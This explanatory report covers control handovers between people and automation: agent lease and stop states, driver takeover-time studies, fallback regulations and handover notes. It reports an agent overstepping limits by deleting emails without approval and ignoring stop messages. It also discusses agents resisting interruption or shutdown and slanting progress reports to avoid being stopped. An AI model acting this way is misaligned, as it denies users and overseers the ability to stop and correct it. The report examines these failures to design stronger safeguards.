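The table below adapts the exchange of controls to an agent that operates a computer. The gate that enforces the lock also enforces the transitions in the table. "Paused" means that neither party's changes go through. It is the safe state the system falls back to when nobody takes control in time.

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in control | Agent asks the person to take over | Transfer pending, to person |
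| Agent in control | Person takes control | Person in control |
| Agent in control | Agent's lease expires | Paused |
| Transfer pending, to person | Person accepts | Person in control |
| Transfer pending, to person | Person tells the agent to carry on | Agent in control |
| Transfer pending, to person | Nobody answers in time | Paused |
| Person in control | Person offers control to the agent | Transfer pending, to agent |
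| Transfer pending, to agent | Agent reads the current state and accepts | Agent in control |
| Transfer pending, to agent | Agent declines or doesn't answer, or the person starts typing again | Person in control |
| Paused | Person takes control | Person in control |
| Paused | Person tells the agent to resume | Transfer pending, to agent |
| Any state | Person presses stop | Paused |

Suppose an agent is booking a train ticket and reaches the payment page. It asks its user to enter a card number, which makes the transfer pending. When the user accepts, the gate issues a new fencing token and then tells both parties that the user has control. This message serves the same purpose as the instructor's repetition. After paying, the user offers control back. The agent takes a new screenshot and accepts, and the gate again tells both parties who has control. If the user starts typing a discount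 code before the agent accepts, the user keeps control.

An agent that has asked for help should stop acting if the task can wait, as a payment page usually can. Some work needs attention during the transfer, just as a pilot who offers the controls has to keep flying. For example, an agent halfway through moving an online shop to a new server may need to keep a notice on the site telling customers that the shop is closed. The designer can allow a short list of such holding actions while a transfer is pending. How long the gate should wait for an answer depends on the task and on how quickly people can respond.

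A transfer that the agent starts takes effect only when the person accepts it, because the person might be asleep when the agent announces that it has finished. If the person doesn't accept, the task pauses. The agent should also be free to decline a handback. If the person has closed a file that the agent needs, for example, it's better for the agent to report this than to accept control and guess.

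As in the earlier pseudocode, the agent can't take control from the person. It can't end a pause by itself either.

### Why a takeover should not need the agent's consent

A person often takes over because the agent has misunderstood something. An agent that is deleting the wrong folder would presumably choose to continue, so requiring its permission would let the mistaken agent decide whether to hand over control. The agent may also be unable to answer because the program has frozen or the model is still producing its next action. Feng and colleagues make a related point about letting the agent decide when to involve a person, and they recommend controls that let users reassert their authority themselves. They also distinguish a takeover from an interruption, which only pauses or stops the agent. A product needs both, because a user who wants the agent to stop may not be ready to do its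 work.

The main argument for asking the agent first is that it may have information the user lacks. For example, a user might take over while the agent is replacing a file, without knowing that the old version is gone and the new one is incomplete. The agent can supply that information without having a veto. The gate can block new actions immediately, then warn that the file is incomplete and let the user decide what to do.

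Accidental takeovers are another problem. People grab the controls in an emergency, so a designer should let ordinary typing or a deliberate mouse movement take control, as well as a button. But a nudge to the desk can also move a mouse. Airbus uses a force threshold to prevent accidental takeovers. While the autopilot is flying, the sidesticks lock in the neutral position, and a pilot who pushes hard enough unlocks them, disconnects the autopilot and sets off an alert, according to FlyByWire. An agent's software could similarly ignore mouse movements of a few pixels, and announce the change of control when a larger one triggers it.

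### Actions already under way

Blocking the agent's next action does not resolve what to do with the one in progress. Feng and colleagues ask whether to abort it immediately, finish the current step or roll back, but they do not settle when each is appropriate, which depends on the state a half-finished action would leave behind.

Aborting is suitable when an unfinished action leaves behind nothing important. If an agent is downloading a large report when the user takes over, the software can cancel the download and delete the partial file. The agent can restart the download later.

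It makes sense for an agent to finish its current step before handing over control when stopping halfway would do more harm than completing it. For example, saving a spreadsheet may take half a second, and an interruption could leave a file that won't open, so the software should let the save finish first. The step needs a time limit, however, or an agent could delay a takeover by describing an hour's work as one step.

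Rolling back an action restores the state before it. Suppose an agent is converting 2,000 customer records to a new format and the user stops it after 500. Leaving two formats in the database could break other programs, and finishing would complete a change the user may not want. If the agent made the changes inside a transaction, the database can undo all 500 together. The designer has to arrange this beforehand, since a system can only restore what it has recorded. Restoring an old copy would also erase any changes other people have made since.

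Nobody can roll back an email that has reached its recipient. The agent or user can only compensate, for example by sending a correction. The "undo send" button in some mail programs delays the message for a few seconds, so pressing it is an abort, not a rollback. Such actions need protection beforehand, through a delay or a request for approval. Splitting the work also helps. If an agent has to send 200 invitations, the software can check for a stop request before each one, so a user who notices the wrong date after 60 have gone out can prevent the other 140.

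Before the agent uses a tool, the software around the agent should have a rule for handling that tool during a takeover. Working this out at that point would take time, and the agent being stopped shouldn't decide whether its own action is too important to abort.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to look through an email inbox. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users run on their own computers and can instruct through messaging apps. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini at home. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, reproduces Yue's posts about what happened and a screenshot of the conversation.

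Yue asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same approach had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows this window, the software replaces older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue reported that the instruction to wait was lost during compaction. The agent, which still had its task, started deleting emails without waiting for approval.

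At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes Yue sent "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one it had labelled a "nuclear option" for all emails older than 15 February that were not on its keep list. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and ran to the Mac mini. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that killing the relevant processes there ended the deletions. The agent later apologised and said it would save the instruction as a permanent rule.

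OpenClaw did have a way to stop. *Slash commands*, from a copy of its documentation from just before the incident, lists a `/stop` command, and other users told Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked. Any person would have understood Yue's messages, but they apparently did not match the phrases the software recognised. A release about two days later added more phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", though the release notes in OpenClaw (2026) don't mention the incident. The current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* covers all three of Yue's commands.

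Even a longer list of stop phrases would miss some orders, because the phrase has to be the whole message. "Stop, those are my tax records" would not match. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the software by default passes other messages to the model after its current tool calls have finished, so an urgent message can be left waiting behind the action it is meant to prevent. The model then has to read the message, understand it as an order to stop, and comply. That documentation describes a version from later in 2026, so it does not establish how the software handled Yue's messages in February.

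### A stop channel outside the model

Two protections failed in Yue's case. The rule against deleting was only text in the conversation, and the commands to stop apparently worked only if the model acted on them. Saving the rule in a file that survives compaction, as the agent proposed, would have made it harder to lose, but the model could still have disregarded it. Giving the agent permission to read the inbox but not to delete anything until Yue approved would have been a stronger protection.

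A stop command should work even if the model has lost every instruction it received. The messaging software can recognise the command and send it directly to the gate, which then refuses all further actions by the agent. Killing the processes at the Mac mini worked for a similar reason, because the operating system can end a program without its cooperation. But Yue had to be at the machine. A stop button in the phone app that contacted the gate would have offered the same protection from a distance. If the gate ran on the same computer as the agent and that computer froze, the user would need another way to stop the agent, such as withdrawing its access through the email provider.

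The stop also has to apply to work the agent has already started or scheduled. OpenClaw cancels the user's queued requests before it aborts the active one, so that the next request doesn't start as soon as the current one ends. Background programs are harder to stop. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to run a `kill` command, so the stop depends on the model again. The gate should keep its own list of processes the agent has started and end them itself.

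The software should then show the user what has stopped and what it could not stop. The gate must send this message, because an agent could report that it has stopped while a script it launched is still running.

Making a stop easy to trigger will cause some false alarms. OpenClaw has an optional mode in which any new message aborts the current task, so even "also check the spam folder" would interrupt the work, which would be annoying as a default. A large stop button avoids the need to interpret language. Where users can only type, the software should pause if it is unsure whether a message means stop, because resuming a paused task takes seconds and recovering deleted emails may be impossible.

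### Agents with no incentive to resist

A stop channel is less dependable if the agent has a reason to work against it. An agent that earns rewards for finishing tasks might learn to avoid interruptions because they reduce its rewards. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong examined how to prevent this.

In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by going outside to carry boxes in. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and brings it indoors. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot receives for going out, so it may learn to stay inside, even though carrying boxes is the more valuable job. By protecting the robot from the rain, the person has in effect changed its task.

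Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. A method called Q-learning estimates the long-term value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum is over all the actions available next. If a person forces the robot to do something else, Q-learning still uses the value of the best action it could have taken. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that actually came next, so forced actions lower its estimate of whatever led to them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that interruptions don't change the behaviour it eventually learns, and that a small modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible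 too.

The proof treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's choice of action. It also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so people can't interrupt it every time. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and an agent managing an inbox cannot delete it thousands of times to learn the value of doing so. Developers also commonly train language models with methods that reinforce whole sequences of actions according to their reward. If interrupted attempts receive less reward, this training could favour sequences that avoid interruption. Even in theory, a safely interruptible agent has no incentive either to disable its stop button or to keep it working.

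*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, models a robot's incentive to let a person switch it off. The robot wants to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, where switching off has value zero. If the person knows $U$ and always chooses correctly, letting them decide has an expected value of $E[\max(U,0)]$. If the robot chooses alone, the expected value is $\max(E[U],0)$, which can't be higher. The robot can benefit from letting the person decide because their choice reflects information the robot lacks.

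Suppose an agent is considering deleting a batch of old emails. It estimates an 80% chance that this would be worth 10 to the user and a 20% chance that it would be worth −30. Deleting immediately is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$ on average. If the agent waits for the user to decide, and the user decides correctly, the emails are deleted only when that benefits the user, so waiting is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ on average.

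Now suppose the user makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, sometimes blocking a useful deletion and sometimes allowing a harmful one. Waiting is then worth 7.3, still far more than the 2 for deleting immediately. But if the agent is 99% sure that the deletion is useful, deleting immediately is worth 9.6 and waiting only 9.39, so by its own estimate the agent would do better to disregard the user.

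The agent's confidence could be misplaced. Yue's agent, for instance, lacked the most important instruction. Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), showed that mistakes in how programmers specify an agent's possible goals can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. The game also assumes that the agent pursues the person's interests, which may not hold for a language model. In some experiments, language-model agents have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

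Carey argued for systems that shut down correctly under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works, instead of depending on everything the agent believes about its goals. A gate that refuses the agent's actions could be such a module if the agent has no permission to change it. Someone would still have to decide to press stop, and an agent with a reason to avoid interruption might leave the gate alone but omit from its progress reports anything that would lead the user to stop it.

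## How long drivers need to take over from automation

How long an agent's software should wait for an answer before pausing the task depends partly on how fast people can respond. Researchers have measured this mostly in driving simulators. A Level 3 car may ask the driver to take over while the driver is reading and the car is seconds away from something it cannot handle. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the car reaches what it cannot handle. Takeover time is the time between the request and the driver's first control action.

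### From hearing the request to acting on it

A driver who gets a takeover request has to notice it, look up, move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals, work out what is happening on the road, choose a response, and brake or steer. These stages overlap, so a driver may reach for the wheel while still scanning the road. With a warning of 5 to 7 seconds, drivers typically look at the road within a second and touch the wheel about a second later.

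*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the wheel than to perceive and process the request to take over.

Researchers also disagree about which action ends a takeover. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two conventions. Some researchers measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. They exclude smaller movements because these may only be steadying the car. The time drivers take to get physically ready varies little between situations, so a study that stops measuring at that point will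 miss most of the effect of a difficult scene.

Even a deliberate input can come before the driver understands the situation. A driver who looks up and sees a stationary car ahead can brake at once without knowing whether a lorry is close behind. Changing lanes safely requires checking the mirror and looking over the shoulder, but takeover time ends at the first input whether or not the driver has done so.

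### Five seconds of warning compared with seven

An early experiment at BMW shows the difference between acting and understanding. Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back* (2013), put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. The researchers said that the system was flawless and would alert the drivers if they had to take over. The drivers did a visual search task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and a tone and a dashboard icon simultaneously signalled the driver to take over. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the crash, and half had 7.

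The drivers with 5 seconds first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. Those with 7 seconds first braked after 3.10 seconds and first steered after 3.65. The first input of either kind came after an average of about 2.1 seconds in the 5-second group and 2.9 in the 7-second group. So drivers with two extra seconds spent about 0.8 of them before acting and had about 1.2 more for the manoeuvre.

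The faster group did not drive better. They braked more, and three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers who changed lane did not look over their shoulder first. The researchers had left the middle lane empty, but the drivers could not know that without checking. If a car had been in the blind spot, reacting quickly could have led to a collision.

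A separate group, who drove by hand and met the same crash without a warning tone, handled it much more gently. With 5 seconds available, peak acceleration (which includes braking and swerving) averaged 2.9 m/s² for these drivers and 6.8 m/s² for those taking over from automation. With 7 seconds, the figures were 1.8 and 5.7. Drivers returning from another task were therefore rougher with 7 seconds than manual drivers were with 5.

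Gold and colleagues' groups were small, with 28 drivers in the automated condition and 13 in the manual one after exclusions, and the difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant. The experiment gives stronger support to the claim that automation leaves drivers less prepared than to the claim that 7 seconds is safer than 5. It doesn't establish that 7 seconds is enough, although many later experiments adopted that figure.

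### What makes a takeover faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments, most of them on automation at Level 3 or above, with 4,556 participants in total. They collected 520 average takeover times, one for each condition in each experiment. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

The top of that range is misleading because it comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. They presumably could have taken over sooner but had no reason to. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Du and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the data and found that every other average was 8.7 seconds or less.

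To isolate the effect of each factor, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
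| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Any request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, instead of by sight alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the others.

Drivers with a larger time budget take longer to take over, partly by choice. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to respond quickly from their motivation to do so. Drivers who have time check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over. According to Ayoub and colleagues, earlier meta-analyses found that each additional second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time, though the effect may disappear when the warning is very short. Drivers therefore still have most of any extra time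 for the manoeuvre.

Using a handheld device delays takeover much more than a purely visual task does, probably because the driver has to put the device down. Zhang and colleagues recommend forbidding handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option. Listening to something or doing mental arithmetic had no clear effect on takeover time. Age also had no clear effect, perhaps because older drivers compensate by being more cautious or less absorbed in other tasks.

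Drivers take longer to take over in traffic because they have more to look at before they can act. They get faster with practice, so many published averages understate how long takeovers would take in everyday driving. In 92 of the 129 experiments, each participant went through more than one condition, whereas the owner of a reliable car might go months between takeover requests.

The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and only five used a real car. Drivers may feel less urgency in a simulator because nobody can get hurt. In their review, Liang and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Those times are shorter than many from simulators, but they probably came from test drivers, whose job was to expect trouble.

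### Takeovers without a request

Drivers using Level 2 automation often take over without being asked, so there is no request from which to time their response. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied such takeovers on real roads. Their dataset has 16,446 clips from 364 drivers, and each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off. After reviewing the clips, they kept 6,206 in which the driver took over while staying in lane or following another vehicle, and left out planned turns, lane changes and stops at red lights.

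In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, partly because pressing the brake is one way to switch the assistance off. Takeover time measured from disengagement is therefore negative in most of these cases. Measuring it from when the danger appeared requires someone to judge that moment from the video. Neither measure is comparable to the 2.72 seconds from the experiments.

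Wang and Zhou instead measured how the safety margin changed, using time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

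That sounds alarming, but a falling time to collision doesn't mean the driver has failed. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the gap is $s$ and the closing speed is $c$, time to collision rises only when the driver slows the car, relative to the one ahead, by more than

$$\frac{c^2}{s} = \frac{10^2}{30} \approx 3.3\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

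If the driver brakes steadily at 2 m/s² and the other car keeps its speed, time to collision first drops to about 2.2 seconds. But the gap stops closing after 5 seconds, when the cars are still 5 metres apart. The result shows that the dangerous period often continues after the driver has control. Wang and Zhou argue that collision-avoidance systems should keep assessing the danger then, while the driver's braking is still building up.

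Many of the drivers in the dataset contributed recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people install themselves, so they are probably more interested in the technology than most car owners. The dataset also includes a clip only if the assistance switched off, so it would miss drivers who should have taken over and didn't. This matters because people who monitor automation often fail to notice its errors.

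### Why the average is a poor basis for a time budget

Most takeover times cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slower responses, because response time can't fall below zero but a distracted driver can take almost any amount of time. If the median were 3 seconds, half of drivers would take longer, and some much longer. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton found a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds among only 26 drivers in non-urgent conditions. Stanton told The Engineer, in *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, that designers need to accommodate the full range of response times instead of working from a mean or median.

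A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Take the first steering inputs of Gold and colleagues' 7-second group, with a mean of 3.65 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.33. Assume that individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for response times, in which the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve. For a mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$, the bell curve has

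$$\sigma^2 = \ln\left(1 + \frac{d^2}{m^2}\right), \qquad \mu = \ln m - \frac{\sigma^2}{2},$$

which gives $\sigma = 0.353$ and $\mu = 1.232$. The share of drivers who take longer than $b$ seconds is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln b - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 7 seconds, the fraction in brackets is 2.02, and 2.2% of drivers are late.

A driver who is 7 seconds from an obstacle and first touches the wheel after 6.9 seconds will hit it. If steering around it takes 2 seconds, the first input has to come within 5 seconds, and 14% of drivers miss that deadline.

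| Time budget | Drivers with no input by the end | Drivers who start too late for a 2-second manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 3.65 s (the mean) | 43% | 98% |
| 5 s | 14% | 65% |
| 7 s | 2.2% | 14% |
| 10 s | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Drivers respond faster when they have less time, which the table does not take into account. Those given a 5-second warning first steered after 2.27 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.66. The same calculation estimates that only 0.2% of them would take longer than 5 seconds, and that 13% would steer too late for the manoeuvre. Using the 7-second data would therefore overestimate how many drivers miss a 5-second deadline. But the faster responses came with needless stops and unchecked blind spots, which a count of missed deadlines leaves out.

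The smallest percentages also depend heavily on the assumed distribution. With the log-normal, about one driver in 800 takes longer than 10 seconds. With a normal distribution of the same mean and standard deviation, about one in a million does. Neither 13 drivers nor 520 averages are enough data to determine which is right. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis is unsuitable for setting a safe time budget, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. No budget measured in seconds would be long enough for a sleeping driver.

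### Fitting the time budget to the driver

In the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed, recommended time budgets for taking over ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. The studies used different speeds, tasks and standards of success, so there may be no single right answer. One group concluded that 7 seconds suited speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h. In another study, older participants preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

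Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive time budget, which the car would calculate for each takeover:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}.$$

The car would predict the takeover time from things it can observe, such as where the driver is looking, whether their hands are near the wheel, and how heavy the traffic is. The buffer is time for the manoeuvre, with some allowance for a wrong prediction. Across the studies where the buffer could be calculated, the recommended time budget left an average of 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

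The researchers also think a time budget can be too long. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may treat the request as a false alarm and go back to their film. Outcomes would improve as the budget grew, level off, and then slowly get worse. This is plausible, but the curve in the review is a sketch, and the researchers call for experiments to measure it.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), from the same team, describes a first attempt at choosing the buffer. In a simulator, 57 people each took over nine times at 100 km/h, with three levels of traffic and three levels of a memory task. Every request came 7 seconds before the car would have collided. All the takeovers succeeded, but drivers generally wanted more time. In heavier traffic they braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. Harder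 memory tasks also brought them closer to a collision. Zhang and colleagues had found no clear effect of mental load on takeover time, so a study that recorded only that time could have missed this harm.

Safety and comfort were best with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds, but the researchers never varied the buffer directly. The time budget was always 7 seconds, so a driver with a 6-second buffer was one who had taken over in 1 second. Such drivers may have done well because they were skilled or because the scene was easy, and giving a slow driver a 6-second buffer might not have the same effect. The experiment also couldn't show that buffers longer than 6 seconds bring no further benefit, because hardly anyone could have taken over in under 1 second.

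From the drivers' stated preferences, the team derived a rule that adds 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is more. The rule's average error against those preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds. But the added time drops abruptly at the 3-second threshold, so a driver predicted to need 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 in total, while a slower one predicted to need 3.1 would get only 8.4. The researchers also fitted a smooth formula to the same data, which would avoid this drop. They have not yet tested the rule or the formula with drivers who experience a changing time budget.

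Sensor range and speed also limit how much time a car can give the driver, whatever the formula recommends. If the sensors recognise an obstacle 200 metres away, a car travelling at 130 km/h will reach it in 5.5 seconds, while one travelling at 80 km/h will take 9 seconds. Slowing down early therefore gives the driver more time. Zhang and colleagues suggest other ways to do this, such as longer-range sensors and warnings sent between cars.

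### What the car does if nobody takes over

Since some drivers will miss any deadline, a Level 3 car needs a fallback state, a safe condition that it can reach without them. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires one for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a lane without further driver input. The regulation applies on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a page that tracks amendments, it took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

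The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand. A demand can come from a planned event, which is known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the car's route, or from an unplanned but likely event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. As soon as the car issues a demand, it must switch off any built-in display that the driver was using for something other than driving. This stops a film on the dashboard but does not affect a phone in the driver's hand, which Zhang and colleagues found causes more delay.

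The car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver hasn't taken control by the end of the transition phase, or if there is a severe failure. It might stop on the hard shoulder, in the slowest lane or in its current lane. Some risk remains, because a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard to everyone behind it.

Under the regulation, the active system has to manage all situations, including sudden dangers, and must perform an emergency manoeuvre by itself if a collision is imminent. This makes the crash scene in Gold and colleagues' simulator look somewhat artificial. A car travelling at 120 km/h can stop within the distance it would otherwise cover in 7 seconds by braking at about 2.4 m/s², or within the 5-second distance by braking at 3.3 m/s². Both are below 5 m/s², the level at which a collision risk starts to count as imminent under the regulation. A car that detected the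 crash when the simulator issued its request could have stopped without the driver's help. The driver's response would then affect how smoothly the journey continued more than whether anyone was hurt.

Manufacturers can also give drivers more time than most experiments did. Mercedes-Benz, for example, allows 10 seconds to resume control, according to Liang and colleagues' account of the 2025 experiment.

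In June 2026, the UN body responsible for vehicle rules adopted the first global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles. Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules for approving these vehicles will be Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the drafters amended the fallback requirements shortly before adoption. A vehicle with no driver on board can't hand over control to a driver in a few seconds, so it has to be able to reach a safe state by itself.

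### Deadlines in agent tasks

Unlike a car at motorway speed, many agents can pause until a person answers. An agent drafting a report can wait until the next morning to find out which sales figures to use. The delay may be annoying, but the user isn't under the same pressure as a driver with 7 seconds to take over. Designers shouldn't add a countdown to such a request, because a hurried answer is likely to be worse.

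Other tasks do have deadlines, and the person's response has to fit within them:

| Agent's task | What happens during the wait | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report | Nothing urgent | Save the draft and pause |
| Paying for a reserved ticket | The reservation runs out | Let it lapse and tell the user |
| Answering a customer in a live chat | The customer may leave | Promise a reply from a person later |
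| Moving an online shop to a new server | The shop stays closed | Switch back to the old server |

The right fallback depends on the task, and pausing is not always safe. If an agent stops during the server move, the shop stays closed until someone notices. The designer has to choose the fallback and check that it works before the agent starts, just as a car must be able to stop safely before it requests a takeover.

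Takeover times from driving experiments don't apply to AI agents. A driver should be awake and is sitting within reach of the controls. An agent's user may be in a meeting, on a plane or asleep, so noticing the request could take hours, while the remaining stages take minutes. Someone who runs several agents may also have other requests waiting. Late responses would then be common, and the agent would often use its fallback. A fallback that is tolerable once a year, such as losing a reservation, may be unacceptable every week.

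The relation between the time budget and the task does apply to AI agents. Suppose a website holds a train ticket for 10 minutes and the user needs one minute to enter a card number. The user then has 9 minutes to see the notification and check that the ticket is right. A second notification might help, but the agent could also avoid the problem by asking earlier. Payment is a planned event, like the motorway exit, because the agent can predict from the start that it will need a card. It can find a suitable train, ask whether the user is ready to pay, and make the reservation only when they answer.

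Users can respond to an agent quickly but poorly, as drivers did in the simulator. A user who types a card number within 20 seconds may not have noticed that the ticket is for the wrong day. The software should therefore not treat the first keystroke as proof that the user understands what they are taking over.

Some work can't safely pause for a human or return to an earlier state. If the agent's server move would overwrite the only copy of the shop's orders, the agent can't fall back to the old server. The owner should then be at the keyboard before the agent begins, because a request sent halfway through may not reach them in time.

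## Passing on the state of the work in both directions

A person who takes control in time can still do the wrong thing if they don't know how far the agent has got. The agent has the same problem when it gets control back, because the person may have changed things while it was stopped.

### What a handover note should contain

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip from London to Vienna for a conference. The agent buys the flights and reserves a hotel room, but the hotel's payment page then asks for a code that the bank has sent to the user's phone. At 16:20 the agent stops and gives the user this note:

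| Item | Agent's note to the user |
|---|---|
| Goal | Attend the conference in Vienna on 12–13 May. Budget of £700 for flights, hotel and airport transfers |
| Done | Return flights bought for £210, out on 11 May and back on 14 May |
| Half done | Room at Hotel A reserved for three nights at £390, not paid |
| Not started | Airport transfers. Plan: taxis, about £70 in total |
| Promised to others | Told the organiser by email that you will be at the dinner on 11 May |
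| Uncertain | Whether the £390 includes the local tourist tax |
| If nobody acts | The hotel releases the room at 18:00. The flights stay booked |
| Needed from you | The code from your bank |

The list of finished work stops the user from buying the flights again. Half-done work needs its own line because it is easy to mistake for finished or unstarted work. A user who sees a reservation number might assume the room is paid for, and one who sees no receipt might book another. The promise to the organiser matters because it doesn't appear on the hotel's website. A user who didn't know they were expected at the dinner could miss it by moving the outward flight to the morning of 12 May. The line about what happens if nobody acts helps the user decide whether to deal with the request now or after a meeting.

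The note can link to details the user may not need instead of including them. The agent may have compared forty hotels, but the user needs that list only if they reject Hotel A.

### Rebuilding the state from memory

People who return to an interrupted task have to work out where they were. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research on interruptions to explain why this is hard. Memory of less prominent goals fades during an interruption, and people recover them by reviewing cues in their surroundings, such as an open document. Someone taking over from an agent is worse off, because they have no memory of the work to recover and the agent chose which windows to leave open.

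Checking takes effort, so people skip it. Bishop and colleagues cite a study of junior doctors preparing to hand over their patients. The longer a piece of information took to verify, the more likely the doctors were to rely on memory alone, and they made more errors as a result. A handover note should therefore make its claims quick to check, for example by linking "flights bought" to the airline's receipt.

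### Structured handovers in hospitals

Hospitals have the best evidence on whether a standard format helps, because doctors hand over patients at every change of shift. One widely used format is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

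Starmer, Spector and colleagues introduced the I-PASS handoff program on children's wards at nine hospitals and reviewed 10,740 admissions (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm caused by an error, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the patients were healthier in the second period. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

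The researchers compared each hospital with itself before and after the change, without randomising, so something else may have improved at the same time. The doctors also got workshops, practice sessions, feedback from senior staff and a poster campaign, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the format from that of the training. Handovers became more complete at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Medication errors, about half of the total at the start, did not fall significantly.

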